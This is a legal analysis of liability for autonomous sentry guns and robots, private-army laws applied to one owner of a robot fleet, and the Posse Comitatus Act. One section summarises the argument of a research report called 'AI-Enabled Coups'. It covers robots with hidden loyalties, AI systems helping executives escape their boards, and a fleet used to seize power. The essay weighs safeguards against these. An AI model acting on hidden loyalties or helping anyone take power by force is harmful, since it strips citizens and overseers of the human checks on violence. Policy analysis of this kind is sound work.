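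Laws that favour residents do not clearly justify force used by a device when nobody is present. Most states have some form of castle doctrine, which limits or removes a resident's duty to retreat but, according to FindLaw, still requires a reasonable belief in an imminent threat. Some states presume that a resident who used force against a home intruder acted in self-defence. Lee (2024) lists these states and separately lists those where prosecutors can rebut the presumption. Such laws commonly require that the resident knew or had reason to believe that someone was breaking in. They also protect dwellings, while the sentry gun in the test case fires at people still on the lawn.

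The sleeping owner's position is better in a civil case, because liability under the Restatement depends on the facts and not on his beliefs. If the man at the window had come to kill him, the owner would probably owe no damages. In a criminal case outside California, a court might excuse him on the same ground. In California he would have to persuade a court to limit *Ceballos* to empty buildings, but the remark in that opinion that guilt should not depend on luck applies equally to occupied ones.

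He could avoid most of this uncertainty by having the system wake him and show him the picture before it fires. The weapon would then be remote-controlled, and a court would ask whether his own belief was reasonable given what he saw on the screen.

### Criminal responsibility for an unlawful shot

If the sentry gun kills a neighbour who has crossed the lawn at night to look for her cat, a prosecutor would begin with an act by the homeowner, which is easy to identify because he armed the gun. How serious the crime is depends on his state of mind when he armed it.

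If the owner set the gun to kill burglars, he probably committed murder even though he never meant to hurt the neighbour, because under the Model Penal Code a purpose to kill one person counts when a different person dies. He might say that he meant the gun to fire only at someone who was about to kill him. That limited purpose is not a purpose to kill unlawfully, so the prosecutor would have to show that the settings were broader than he claims. In *Katko*, Edward Briney said that he "did not intend to injure anyone", although he had loaded the shotgun and aimed it at leg height. One judge dissented over intent and punitive damages, according to Casebriefs. Software settings and logs would usually be better evidence of intent than an account like Briney's.

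If there was no intent, the prosecutor could try to prove that the owner was reckless, meaning that he knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it. The charge would then usually be manslaughter. A log showing that the gun had already tracked the neighbour's children would be strong evidence of recklessness. Negligence requires only that he should have known of the risk. Many states have a lesser crime of negligent homicide, but it requires gross carelessness, well beyond what would make him liable in a civil case.

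The prosecutor must also prove causation. The neighbour would have lived if the owner had left the gun unarmed, but the Code also requires that the death not be "too remote or accidental" to have a just bearing on the owner's guilt. Courts in trap-gun cases readily found causation, even though the victims themselves pulled the wires. A gun that shoots a person is doing what its owner armed it to do, so complicated software between the arming and the shot does not make the death too remote. If a hacker took over the gun and fired it, the hacker would be the killer, though the owner might still be negligent if he had never changed the default password.

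The responsibility is harder to place when several people contributed to the shot:

- **The owner** is the obvious defendant if he armed the gun himself. If he leased it to somebody else and had no reason to expect misuse, owning it is not enough to make him guilty of homicide.
- **The operator** of the warehouse fleet can halt a robot. If he sees one aim at a man with his hands up and does nothing, a prosecutor could argue that he had a duty to stop it and was reckless.
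- **The installer** is an accomplice under the Code only if his purpose was to promote or help the crime, so an electrician who mounts the gun and does not care what happens next is probably not one. But Iowa punishes "any person" who sets a spring gun, which could include him directly.
- **The software maker** could be guilty of manslaughter if its managers knew that the program often took children for adult intruders and sold it anyway. It would argue that the owner's decision to arm the gun broke the chain of causation. That argument is weak when arming the gun is what customers buy it for.

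The Code holds a person responsible for a crime that he causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to commit, such as a small child whom he tells to steal. A robot is not a person, so this rule does not cover it, but a prosecutor does not need the rule because someone who kills with a robot has used a weapon.

A company can also be convicted, but for a serious crime such as manslaughter, the Code generally requires that the board or a senior manager authorised or "recklessly tolerated" the conduct. A director who read reports of robots shooting at cleaners and kept them on patrol would expose the company to conviction. Carelessness by one control-room employee would not be enough, although some jurisdictions have broader rules.

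### Who pays the victim

If the owner intended the gun to shoot people, the neighbour's family can sue the owner for battery, as Katko sued the Brineys. Home insurance usually excludes injuries that the policyholder intended, so the family may collect very little if the owner is poor.

A negligence claim is broader. The family would have to show that someone owed the neighbour a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her death. The homeowner may have ignored a warning, or the installer may have pointed the camera at a shared path. In the warehouse case, the security company may have given one employee too many robots to watch. If more than one party is liable for the same harm, a court can divide the damages among them.

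Under strict liability, the family would not have to prove carelessness. American courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when everyone is careful. They have mostly declined to apply it to selling or owning ordinary guns, because guns are common and careful people can use them safely. A gun left to shoot by itself is a much better candidate for strict liability, because it is uncommon and its owner cannot take care when care matters most.

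The family could also sue the maker for a defective product. A faulty sensor is a manufacturing defect, software that cannot recognise a child is a design defect, and not disclosing a known error rate is a failure to warn. American courts have disagreed about whether software sold separately is a product, while a 2024 European Union directive treats it as one. Some makers of complete weapons could invoke the federal immunity for gun makers. Military contractors have a separate immunity, but it would not normally cover a sale to a homeowner.

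Replacing a guard with a robot could make the victim's case harder in one respect. When a human guard negligently shoots someone on the job, his employer has to pay even if the company did nothing wrong. A robot is equipment, not an employee, so the victim must prove that someone at the company was negligent, that the robot was defective, or that the company was engaged in a dangerous activity. Courts could extend the employer's rule to robots by analogy. Whether or not they do, a company that replaces guards with robots, partly to save on wages, should not owe victims less compensation as a result.

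### Is there an accountability gap?

Some philosophers think that autonomous machines could cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot always predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them for its actions. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in war. He argued that the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not control the choice, and punishing the machine would be pointless.

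The usual reply is that courts already deal with harm from machines that nobody was controlling at the time. *Accountability for the Actions of Robots*, by Calo, Chizeck and colleagues, gives the example of factory robots, which run on their original programming behind yellow safety lines and are covered by established injury law. Trap guns are an even closer example. Neither Briney nor Ceballos could have predicted who would open the door, and the courts held them responsible partly because they could not control the gun at that moment.

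This reply is convincing for the sentry gun. Someone who leaves a lethal weapon to select its own targets is to blame for that decision, even if he did not foresee the particular mistake. The reply is less convincing for the ten thousand unarmed humanoids. One of them might learn an odd way of clearing a staircase and throw a man down it, even though its engineers had tested it properly and its customer had only asked it to tidy up. Nobody would have been reckless or grossly negligent, so nobody would have committed a crime. The man might still get compensation through a product liability claim, if he could prove a defect from data that the company holds.

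Criminal law does not punish real accidents involving ordinary machines either, as when a car's brakes fail without warning. The bigger danger is that a company will describe foreseeable harm as an accident. Outsiders will find that hard to challenge if one firm wrote the software, another trained it and a third kept the logs. Requiring owners to keep those logs and hand them over would probably help victims more than a new theory of blame.

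### When a person may damage a robot

The opposite case is a person who breaks a robot because it seems about to hurt him. Froomkin and Colangelo (2015) conclude in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* that the ordinary self-defence rules should apply whether the robot is autonomous or remote-controlled. They summarised an earlier draft in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-defense against overflying drones*. The law treats a robot as property and values life far above property, so a person can often use force against a robot that would be unreasonable against a human attacker.

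A warehouse worker being crushed by a humanoid robot may smash its arm, even if the robot costs more than he earns in a year. He can be wrong about the danger as long as his fear is reasonable. Such fear is easier to justify with robots, because most people cannot tell what a robot can do by looking at it.

According to Froomkin and Colangelo, whether someone may damage a robot that threatens only property depends on a rough comparison of costs. A gardener should not destroy a $5,000 delivery robot to save a $50 rose bush, although courts would make some allowance for a hurried decision. They note that this would give manufacturers an awkward incentive to make robots look expensive so that people hesitate to hit them. A drone that merely flies over someone's land does not do enough harm to justify shooting it, especially in a town where the bullet or the wreckage could hit a neighbour.

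Their most disputed claim is that people should have fairly broad freedom to disable a drone that seems to be spying on them, because it may be gone with its recordings before anyone can reach a court. Ryan Calo, another specialist in robot law, is more cautious. In Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, he says that tort law generally "frowns on self-help" and that a person would probably need to face a threat to someone's body, or maybe to property. Calo's view looks safer to rely on. A small-claims court in California found that a man had acted unreasonably in having his son shoot down a neighbour's drone, whether or not it was over his land. Shooting at a drone can also be a federal crime, because federal law prohibits deliberately damaging aircraft.

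These rules do not fully settle whether a trespasser may disable an armed patrol robot. A trespasser in the warehouse has no right to be there, but he keeps his right to life, and the robot may not be used to shoot him to protect goods. If it aims a gun at him, he is very likely entitled to disable it. If it only tells him to leave and he could walk out safely, wrecking it would be criminal damage.

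Froomkin and Colangelo would reduce such confrontations by banning armed robots in the United States, which would give people less reason to fear other robots. They would also require every mobile robot to carry a registration number and markings that show its capabilities, with penalties for false ones. Attacking a robot marked as harmless would then be harder to justify legally. But if enough owners lied, people could once again reasonably treat any unfamiliar robot as a threat.

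## Private armies and the ownership of large robot fleets

Trap-gun law mostly applies after a device has hurt somebody. American states also try to stop private force earlier, by forbidding people to form private armies. The legislators who wrote these bans assumed that an army consists of people, so the bans are poorly suited to an owner of ten thousand robots.

### How the law forbids private armies

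The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Presser v. Illinois*, decided in 1886. Herman Presser belonged to the Lehr und Wehr Verein, a society incorporated in Illinois to teach its members law, political economy and "military and gymnastic exercises". In 1879 he rode through Chicago carrying a cavalry sword and leading about 400 men with rifles. An Illinois statute barred "any body of men whatever", apart from the state militia and federal troops, from forming a military company or parading with arms without the governor's licence. Presser had no licence, and the trial court fined him $10.

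The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and held that states may regulate private military bodies unless their own constitutions prevent it. The Court relied partly on a view it gave up in 2010, that the Second Amendment limits only the federal government. But in *Heller* it had already said that the Amendment "does not prevent the prohibition of private paramilitary organizations". Presser's society was a corporation, but that did not protect him, and it would not protect a robot company either.

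The Institute for Constitutional Advocacy & Protection's *Prohibiting Private Armies at Public Rallies* (2024), a survey from Georgetown University's law school, lists at least one relevant provision in every state. Thirty states ban unauthorised military companies, often in words close to those of the old Illinois statute. Twenty-six ban paramilitary training, which usually means teaching someone to use weapons in a civil disorder, or meeting others to practise with weapons for one. Eighteen broadly ban acting as a police officer or wearing a military uniform without authority.

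Forty-eight state constitutions also place "the military" under civil power. The Institute argues that a private army may violate such a clause because it answers to no civil authority. But the clauses set no penalty. For Alaska, Delaware, Hawaii, Ohio, South Dakota and Utah, the survey lists no other relevant law.

Federal law adds two main offences. The civil disorder statute of 1968, 18 U.S.C. 231, punishes people who teach others to use weapons for a civil disorder, make or transport firearms for one, or obstruct police or firefighters during one. Seditious conspiracy, under 18 U.S.C. 2384, applies when "two or more persons" conspire to overthrow the government or to oppose its authority by force, and carries up to twenty years in prison.

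### Recent laws and cases

Lawyers have often used the state provisions to obtain injunctions. In the 1980s, a Texas court relied on one to stop a Ku Klux Klan militia from intimidating Vietnamese fishermen. After the violent Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017, the Institute sued several militias and white nationalist groups on behalf of the city and its residents. The resulting orders bar the defendants from returning to rallies there in armed groups of "two or more people acting in concert". A defendant who returned alone with forty armed robots would arguably not breach these orders.

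In New Mexico, a heavily armed militia appeared at protests in 2020, supposedly to protect a statue of a conquistador. In October 2022, injunctions barred it from acting as an unauthorised military unit or as police at public gatherings. The survey lists no New Mexico statute against private military companies, so a state may be able to stop a private force without such a law.

Oregon and Vermont passed laws against paramilitary activity in 2023. Vermont's law lets prosecutors seek an injunction against someone who is about to break its ban on paramilitary training. Oregon's law also lets the attorney general act in advance and demand documents and testimony, and it lets victims sue for damages. Maine later banned paramilitary training after neo-Nazi leaders tried to buy land there for a base, according to Brewminate. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Jamie Raskin introduced a federal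 bill against paramilitary activity in 2024, but Congress did not pass it that session.

The best-known recent prosecutions followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Juries convicted leaders of two armed groups, the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys, of seditious conspiracy. Stewart Rhodes of the Oath Keepers received 18 years in prison and Enrique Tarrio of the Proud Boys received 22. President Trump commuted Rhodes's sentence and pardoned Tarrio in January 2025. Neither man had entered the Capitol, so prosecutors proved their roles with messages they sent to followers and testimony from members who had pleaded guilty and cooperated. If a leader's followers were all robots, prosecutors would have the robots' logs but no members who could testify against him.

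### One owner with no human followers

Suppose one man buys a company that has ten thousand humanoid robots, dismisses the staff and lets software run the business. He then buys ten thousand ordinary rifles, which federal firearms law does not forbid. He drills the robots with the rifles on his ranch but has not yet threatened anyone.

| Law | Whom the text describes | Would it cover him? |
|---|---|---|
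| Bans on private military companies | Usually a "body of men" or "body of persons" | Probably not, except in a few states |
| Bans on paramilitary training | Usually someone who teaches another person or meets others to train | No |
| Federal civil disorder statute | Any person, but the disorder must involve violence by three or more persons | No, unless other people join the violence |
| Seditious conspiracy | "Two or more persons" | No |
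| Bans on acting as police | "Any person" | Yes, once his robots do police work |
| UK Public Order Act 1936, section 2 | "Members or adherents" of an "association of persons" | Not as a lone individual |

New York's ban on military companies refers to a "body of men", and Illinois's now refers to "men or women". Other bans require a group of at least two people in Alabama, three under Oregon's new law and five in Connecticut. A court could apply these laws to the ranch owner only by counting robots as people. No American legislature appears to have invited courts to do that, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence.

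A few states define the offence by what the owner does. Arizona's statute reads, "No person, partnership or corporation shall maintain troops under arms," and makes a violation a felony. One person can "maintain" troops alone, so the only doubt is whether robots are "troops". Iowa makes it unlawful for "any person to form a military organization" without the governor's written permission. North Carolina punishes "any person" who organises a military company or drills "as a military body". New Hampshire forbids any "organization" to take on a military character by possessing rifles. A violation is a felony if the offender is not a human being, and the state can confiscate the weapons.

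Under Washington State's constitution, the right to bear arms does not authorise "individuals or corporations to organize, maintain or employ an armed body of men". Legislators in the late nineteenth century knew that a single rich employer could field a private force, because companies were hiring armed detectives against strikers, but they did not foresee a force made up entirely of machines.

In Arizona, prosecutors could argue that the legislature wanted to prevent private military power, and that ten thousand robots with rifles are effectively troops. The owner would answer that "troops" has always meant soldiers, and that the rule of lenity requires courts to resolve any ambiguity in his favor. His answer is stronger in a criminal trial than in a suit for an injunction, where nobody faces prison. Arizona also lets a business keep "armed guards for protection of their property". A warehouse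 owner could rely on that exception for its own robots, but the security company in the second test case would have a weaker claim because it guards other people's property.

The training bans do not cover an owner who loads software into his robots alone, for two reasons. Most require someone to teach "any other person" or to assemble with others, and he does neither. Most also require a plan for a civil disorder, which they define as violence by an assemblage of at least two or three persons. California's definition sets no minimum number, but the state still requires a second person at the training. New Mexico punishes someone who trains alone, but only for violence by two or more persons. A supplier who showed the owner how to arm his robots would be teaching another person, but where the law sets a minimum, the violence the supplier had in mind would still have to involve that many persons.

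The federal civil disorder statute has the same problem. One person can commit the offence of transporting firearms for a disorder, but the disorder must involve violence by three or more persons. If the robots marched into a town and a crowd fought back, people in the crowd might count toward the three, but their resistance would be an odd basis for convicting the owner.

Seditious conspiracy requires an agreement, and an owner cannot conspire with a robot. The owner's company is a legal person, but in 1990 a federal appeals court held that a man could not criminally conspire with a corporation when he was its only shareholder and the only human acting for it. A treason charge is also doubtful, because the Supreme Court said in 1807 that levying war against the United States requires an actual assembly of men. Prosecutors would probably start with the crime of rebellion or insurrection,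 which applies to "whoever" engages in it, although the owner could argue that an insurrection also requires people.

Other laws apply to a lone owner as soon as he uses the robots. Virginia punishes "any person" who falsely exercises the powers of the police, which would include an owner whose robots stopped cars and detained drivers. In Idaho, an individual who commits an act of terrorism, including a crime dangerous to life that is meant to coerce civilians or the government, faces up to life in prison. A lone owner can also be guilty of murder, assault or kidnapping. These laws leave a gap before then, while he is assembling and drilling the force. The threat of later punishment may be enough to deter ordinary crimes, but it does little to deter someone who might succeed in taking control of the courts.

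Section 2 of Britain's Public Order Act 1936 comes closer to covering this period. Parliament passed the Act in response to Oswald Mosley's uniformed Blackshirts. Section 2 applies when the members or adherents of an association are "organised or trained or equipped" to usurp the functions of the police or the armed forces. It also covers groups organised to use or display force for a political purpose. Anyone who helps manage such an association commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison, but a prosecution needs the Attorney General's consent.

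The association can be a company, and its members do not have to march, so a robot company's directors and engineers could be "equipped" with robots as Mosley's men might have been equipped with clubs. A lone owner is outside the section because one person is not an association. If he held the fleet through a company with no other shareholders or staff, a court would have to decide whether that company was an "association of persons", and the natural reading is that it is not.

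At present, a fleet of ten thousand robots would need mechanics, engineers and suppliers, so a prosecutor could usually find a second person for a conspiracy charge. But that person would have to know the plan. A technician who replaces batteries on what he thinks are warehouse robots has not conspired with anybody. Oregon's law is easier to apply to a company with staff, because it covers any three people under a command structure who function in public as a "combat, combat support, law enforcement or security services unit". But it requires a person to be "armed" while patrolling, and an engineer at a desk in another city might not be armed.

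### When an unarmed fleet becomes an armed force

The company in the third test case has employees and no weapons. Suppose its chief executive decides to use the humanoids to occupy a state capitol. Engineers write an update that enables the robots to seize and hold people, the company sends it to the whole fleet, trucks deliver rifles, and the chief executive gives the order.

Before the engineers start work, the fleet is not an armed force under any of these laws. Its capacity for violence is not enough, because the statutes require military organisation, weapons or an unlawful purpose. Once the engineers know what the update is for, their agreement with the chief executive is probably a seditious conspiracy, even though no robot has changed. Prosecutors would therefore have a strong case early on if one engineer reported the plan. If software wrote the update on the chief executive's instructions,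 there would be no agreement and no engineer to report the plan.

Delivering the rifles arms the fleet in the ordinary sense, but not every statute requires weapons. Maryland bans unauthorised military companies without mentioning arms, and Oklahoma's training ban includes the "application of physical force". In those states the update could matter more legally than the rifles. It would also be harder to detect than a delivery of ten thousand rifles, which leaves sales records and requires trucks, because it would look much like the previous month's update.

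The law might treat the robots as weapons even before the company converts them, because the conversion could be so quick. Federal law and many state training bans define a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court held that this definition covers some kits of unassembled gun parts. A beginner had turned one of those kits into a working pistol in 21 minutes, and an update could reach a robot faster than that.

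The comparison still fails for an ordinary humanoid. A kit for making a pistol has no other use, while a warehouse robot has many. If a humanoid picks up a rifle, the rifle, not the robot, expels the bullet. The doctrine would work better against a robot that left the factory with a gun barrel in its arm and lacked only a firing pin. California's definition refers to a "device" that someone could readily convert, rather than a "weapon", but the converted device must still fire a projectile by explosion.

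The law of attempt applies to the owner's conduct, not to the machine. Under the Model Penal Code, a person attempts a crime by taking a "substantial step" that strongly confirms a criminal purpose. Possessing equipment can be such a step if the equipment is specially designed for the crime or has no lawful use in the circumstances. Owning ten thousand household robots would not qualify, but using dummies dressed as legislators to test an update that makes the robots seize people would very likely be attempted kidnapping.

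The law of attempt therefore helps when there is evidence of a plan, but not when the owner has a fleet, a private grudge and no plan yet. It also does not cover the lone owner on his ranch, because forming an army that state law allows is not an attempt to form an unlawful one.

### Who controls the fleet

Tesla, the carmaker Elon Musk runs, is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. On an earnings call in October 2025, Musk defended a pay package worth up to $1 trillion by saying he did not feel comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted". The package could raise his stake in Tesla from 13 per cent to nearly 29 per cent (Fore, 2025, *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*). One of its targets is the delivery of a million Optimus robots, according to The Autopian. Shareholders approved the package that November.

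Musk had a financial reason to make the robots sound important, and "army" was probably a figure of speech for a very large workforce. His remarks are still good evidence that owners understand what is at stake, because he treated votes in the company as influence over the robots. He also wanted his influence limited enough that he could still be dismissed "if I go insane", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025).

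Company law provides a check on a chief executive who controls a robot fleet, since the board can dismiss him and shareholders can replace the board. A dismissed chief executive loses control of human employees because they stop obeying him, but he keeps control of the robots until somebody revokes his access, which may be difficult if he designed the access system.

### The argument that robots make coups easier

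Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who wants to seize power by force has always needed other people, who can refuse, strike or warn the public. Soldiers in established democracies rarely join a coup, partly because each expects the others to stay loyal. If machines that obey one person replace the soldiers, that person no longer has to persuade anyone.

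The argument covers presidents and generals as well as companies. The dangers it describes are machines that are openly loyal to a leader, machines with a loyalty their developer has hidden, and a small group having sole access to the most capable AI. The private version of the threat, which Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, calls "self-built hard power", does not depend on the armed forces buying robots. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own workforce and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones and uses the drones against officials.

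This scenario assumes AI that outperforms top human experts at designing weapons and planning strategy, and robots that can replace manual workers. Robots have advanced much more slowly at physical work than AI has at intellectual work. Foundation's Phantom robot struggled to load a mortar and is far from able to run an arms factory.

The number of robots is also a poor measure of military strength on its own. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, and ten thousand robots would equal at least ten battalions by headcount. But the humanoids in the test case are scattered across homes and warehouses, need charging every few hours and have no weapons. Many customers could stop theirs by shutting it in a cupboard. The company would be much more dangerous if it kept its robots in a few depots near a capital city.

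A more basic objection is that human refusal has not been a very reliable check. Forethought itself counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and people carried out all of them. Robots that reliably refused illegal orders might protect a government better than frightened conscripts do. This is a good argument for building such robots, but it does not apply to robots that obey whoever controls their software.

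Critics can also object that regulating private fleets would concentrate power in the government. If a government can inspect, limit or switch off every private fleet, a president who wants to stay in office illegally has fewer rivals to fear. Forethought would find this objection hard to dismiss, because it treats heads of state as one of the main risks. The objection is a reason to divide supervision between courts, legislators and regulators, and to apply similar limits to the government's own robots.

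### Possible remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to amend the old statutes. A legislature could forbid anyone to maintain an unauthorised military force "whether of persons or of machines", using Arizona's wording as a model. This would cover the man on the ranch without restricting ordinary robot businesses. Legislators would have to define a military force carefully, so that a film company or a robot-combat league did not need the governor's permission. The amendment would not cover an unarmed fleet until its owner started organising it for fighting.

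Registration by fleet size would give earlier warning. Connecticut requires the officers of a private military force to file a sworn statement with the state, including a full list of members, and to update it every year. A similar law for robots could require anyone who controls more than a certain number to report how many there are, where they are and who can give them orders. The count should include every robot a person or company controls, regardless of who owns it. Otherwise an owner could avoid reporting by dividing a fleet among fifty subsidiaries, and a software supplier that commanded a million customer-owned robots would have nothing to report.

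Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. Ten thousand robot vacuum cleaners are harmless, while two hundred strong humanoids could take over a building, so lawmakers would have to consider strength and speed as well as numbers. The register would also be valuable to thieves and hackers.

A hard limit on fleet size would cost much more. If no company could control more than ten thousand humanoids, running the million that Tesla hopes to deliver would take a hundred companies. Customers would pay more, and the companies might all buy their software from the same supplier anyway.

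Forethought recommends supervising machines according to what they could do, because "intended function matters less than capabilities". It would apply military safeguards to general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a coup force, and would also supervise factories that could switch to making weapons. This would close the gap left by the law of attempt, but it is hard to decide which machines to exclude. A car, for example, can ram a gate more effectively than a humanoid robot can, and Tesla's pay package also has a target of a million robotaxis.

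Another proposal is to train robots to follow the law and refuse orders to break it. For private companies, Forethought adds that AI systems should not help executives escape supervision by their boards or shareholders, which addresses Musk's example. But a robot would often lack the facts to judge an order. For example, holding a man against a wall may be kidnapping, or it may be a lawful way to stop him stabbing someone. If the robot refused whenever it was unsure, it would fail people in emergencies, but if it usually obeyed, it could be talked into almost anything. Forethought accepts that strict rules could reduce productivity, which would give owners an excuse to remove them.

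Another proposal is to give autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that works independently of the AI. If household robots had such a switch, a hacker who gained access to it could disable every care robot in a city. Whoever controlled the switch would also have power over the fleet's owner, so a legislature might require a court and a regulator to jointly approve its use.

An owner with sole control of a robot's software could remove both its refusal training and its off-switch. Forethought's advice on AI development would carry over fairly easily to robot updates. More than one person would review all code, different teams would control different stages, and inspectors would keep a digital fingerprint of the approved version to detect tampering. A legislature could require outside approval for any update that increased the force a robot may use on people.

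This rule seems the most useful for a large unarmed fleet, because it applies when the fleet could change. It would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, since several people would again have to agree. The main drawback is delay. If hackers were exploiting a flaw in ten thousand robots, waiting a week for approval could be more dangerous than the update. The rule could let a company send urgent repairs at once if they did not give the robots any new way of using force.

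## Limits on soldiers and hired forces as police

Federal law strictly limits the use of soldiers as police, but it leaves officials much freer to hire a company for the same work. The owner of a large robot fleet might therefore never need to defy the government, because the government could rent the fleet.

### The Posse Comitatus Act

*Posse comitatus* is Latin for "power of the county", meaning the men a sheriff could summon to help him enforce the law. In 1854 the US attorney general advised that federal marshals could summon soldiers as part of a posse. After the Civil War, federal troops protected Black voters in the South. Southern Democrats wanted the troops gone, and in 1878 Congress used an army funding bill to ban the use of soldiers as a posse comitatus. Americans also had an older objection to soldiers acting as police. *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement*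 (Angeloni and Tremitiere, 2026) traces it to the Boston Massacre of 1770, when British troops fired on a crowd and killed five colonists.

The Posse Comitatus Act, 18 U.S.C. 1385, applies to anyone who "willfully uses" any part of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws". The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine. The Act does not cover the Coast Guard, which has police powers at sea. Nobody appears ever to have been convicted under the Act, which is unsurprising, since federal prosecutors answer to the president, who commands the troops. In practice, the Act matters when a state sues for an injunction or a defendant asks a judge to exclude evidence that soldiers gathered.

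Whether the Act covers the National Guard depends on who commands it. As Angeloni and Tremitiere explain, Guard members serving under their governor are outside the Act, even when the federal government pays for the mission. Once the president calls them into federal service, the Act applies to them as it does to other soldiers. The District of Columbia's Guard always answers to the president, so in their view the Act always applies to it.

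Courts worked out what counts as executing the laws after activists occupied the village of Wounded Knee, South Dakota, in 1973. Army officers had advised the FBI and marshals who surrounded the village, and the military had supplied equipment. Defendants argued that this help was illegal, and the judges who heard their cases produced three tests:

- whether soldiers took a direct, active part in law enforcement, for instance by making arrests or searches
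- whether military help pervaded the work of the civilian officers
- whether soldiers used power over civilians that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory", such as ordering them to leave a street

In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, the military breaks the rule if it fails any one of these tests.

The Posse Comitatus Act does not bar uses of the military that the Constitution or Congress has "expressly authorized". The most important exception is the Insurrection Act, at 10 U.S.C. 251 to 255. It lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The president can also act without the state's consent if violence is depriving people of their constitutional rights and the state cannot or will not protect them. The president must first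 order the insurgents to disperse. George H. W. Bush used the Insurrection Act during the 1992 Los Angeles riots, at the governor's request.

The Insurrection Act (10 U.S.C. § 253) lets the president suppress an insurrection by using the militia or the armed forces, "or by any other means". No court appears to have decided whether that includes a hired robot fleet. The phrase is broad enough to cover one, but a judge might hesitate to read it as permission for a private army, because Congress wrote it long before such fleets existed.

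### Troops in American cities in 2025 and 2026

The most thorough recent test of the Act is *Newsom v. Trump*. In June 2025, immigration raids in Los Angeles led to protests, some of them violent. President Trump called 4,000 members of the California National Guard into federal service over Governor Gavin Newsom's objection and sent about 700 Marines. He relied on 10 U.S.C. 12406, a statute about calling up the Guard, and did not invoke the Insurrection Act.

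After a three-day trial, Judge Charles Breyer ruled on 2 September 2025 that the government had violated the Posse Comitatus Act. In his *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he found that armed soldiers had systematically set up perimeters and traffic blockades and controlled crowds. He also found that no rebellion had occurred and that the local police could handle the protests.

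The evidence showed how officials had worked around the rule. The troops' training slides listed twelve forbidden law enforcement functions, but instructors told the troops orally that they could perform four of these (security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control) when protecting federal property, personnel or functions. The instruction came from the top of the Defense Department, which claimed that the Constitution created the exception. An army representative also told federal agencies to replace "security" with "protection" in their requests for troops. At trial the government argued that it could send the troops even where its own assessment found little or no risk.

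Breyer barred the government from using the troops in California for arrests, searches, patrols, crowd control and similar work unless a valid exception applied. His order is not in force because the Ninth Circuit paused it two days later. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit put the government's appeal on hold until it had decided two other appeals in the same case. The appeal was still on hold in July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Newsom v. Trump*.

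The Supreme Court considered the Posse Comitatus Act indirectly in *Trump v. Illinois*, a case about a planned National Guard deployment in Chicago. Section 12406 lets the president call up the Guard if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". The government argued that "regular forces" could include civilian officers, but on 23 December 2025 the majority held that the phrase probably means the regular military. The Washington Times (2025) explained that the president must therefore show that the military could lawfully do the job but would be unable to. The Act usually bars the military from executing the laws, and the government had "failed to identify a source of authority" for an exception (quoted in Michigan Public, 2025).

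The ruling was preliminary, but it immediately led Trump to give up trying to deploy the Guard in California, Illinois and Oregon over their governors' objections. On 23 October 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled that he had probably acted illegally in Los Angeles as well. The panel rejected his claim of a "rebellion" as not even "a colorable assessment", according to a press release from the California Governor's Office (2026), *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, thinks the decision matters mainly because it confirms that courts can review such claims and owe the president only limited deference. The decision concerned Trump's power to call up the Guard, so the appeal over the Posse Comitatus Act remained separate.

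Deployments elsewhere depended on different laws. In Washington, D.C., a trial judge blocked the deployment in November 2025, but an appeals court let it continue, partly because the District is not a state. The army then extended it to the end of 2026. In Memphis, Tennessee's governor sent his own Guard, and a county judge ordered it to leave because he had not followed the required steps. His appeal suspended that order, according to States United's *Backgrounder*, which follows the cases to January 2026.

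Just Security notes that *Trump v. Illinois* did not expressly bar a president from deploying troops domestically under the Insurrection Act or a claimed inherent constitutional power, although the majority's reasoning makes both harder. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, worried that the decision would encourage presidents to send active-duty soldiers instead of the National Guard. Stanford Law School's *Redefining Executive Force After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) raises the same concern, because the Insurrection Act is an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act and section 12406 is not. Neither discusses hired companies, but a president who finds both soldiers and the Guard legally risky would have a reason to consider them.

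### Robots that belong to the army or work for it

If the army had sent a hundred of its own robots to Los Angeles to hold back crowds, with soldiers supervising them from a base, the robots would have been a "part of the Army" in the ordinary sense, and the soldiers would have been using compulsory power over civilians. The absence of soldiers in the street would not have exempted the officer who gave the order from the Posse Comitatus Act.

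It is less certain whether the Posse Comitatus Act applies if the army lends the robots to the city's police without sending soldiers. In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), one of the Wounded Knee cases, a judge held that the Act forbids the direct use of troops but not of military equipment. Congress later passed a law that lets the Pentagon make equipment available to civilian police. The distinction between troops and equipment worked well for trucks, which could not patrol a street without a driver, but a robot that can stop and search people is equipment that does a soldier's job.

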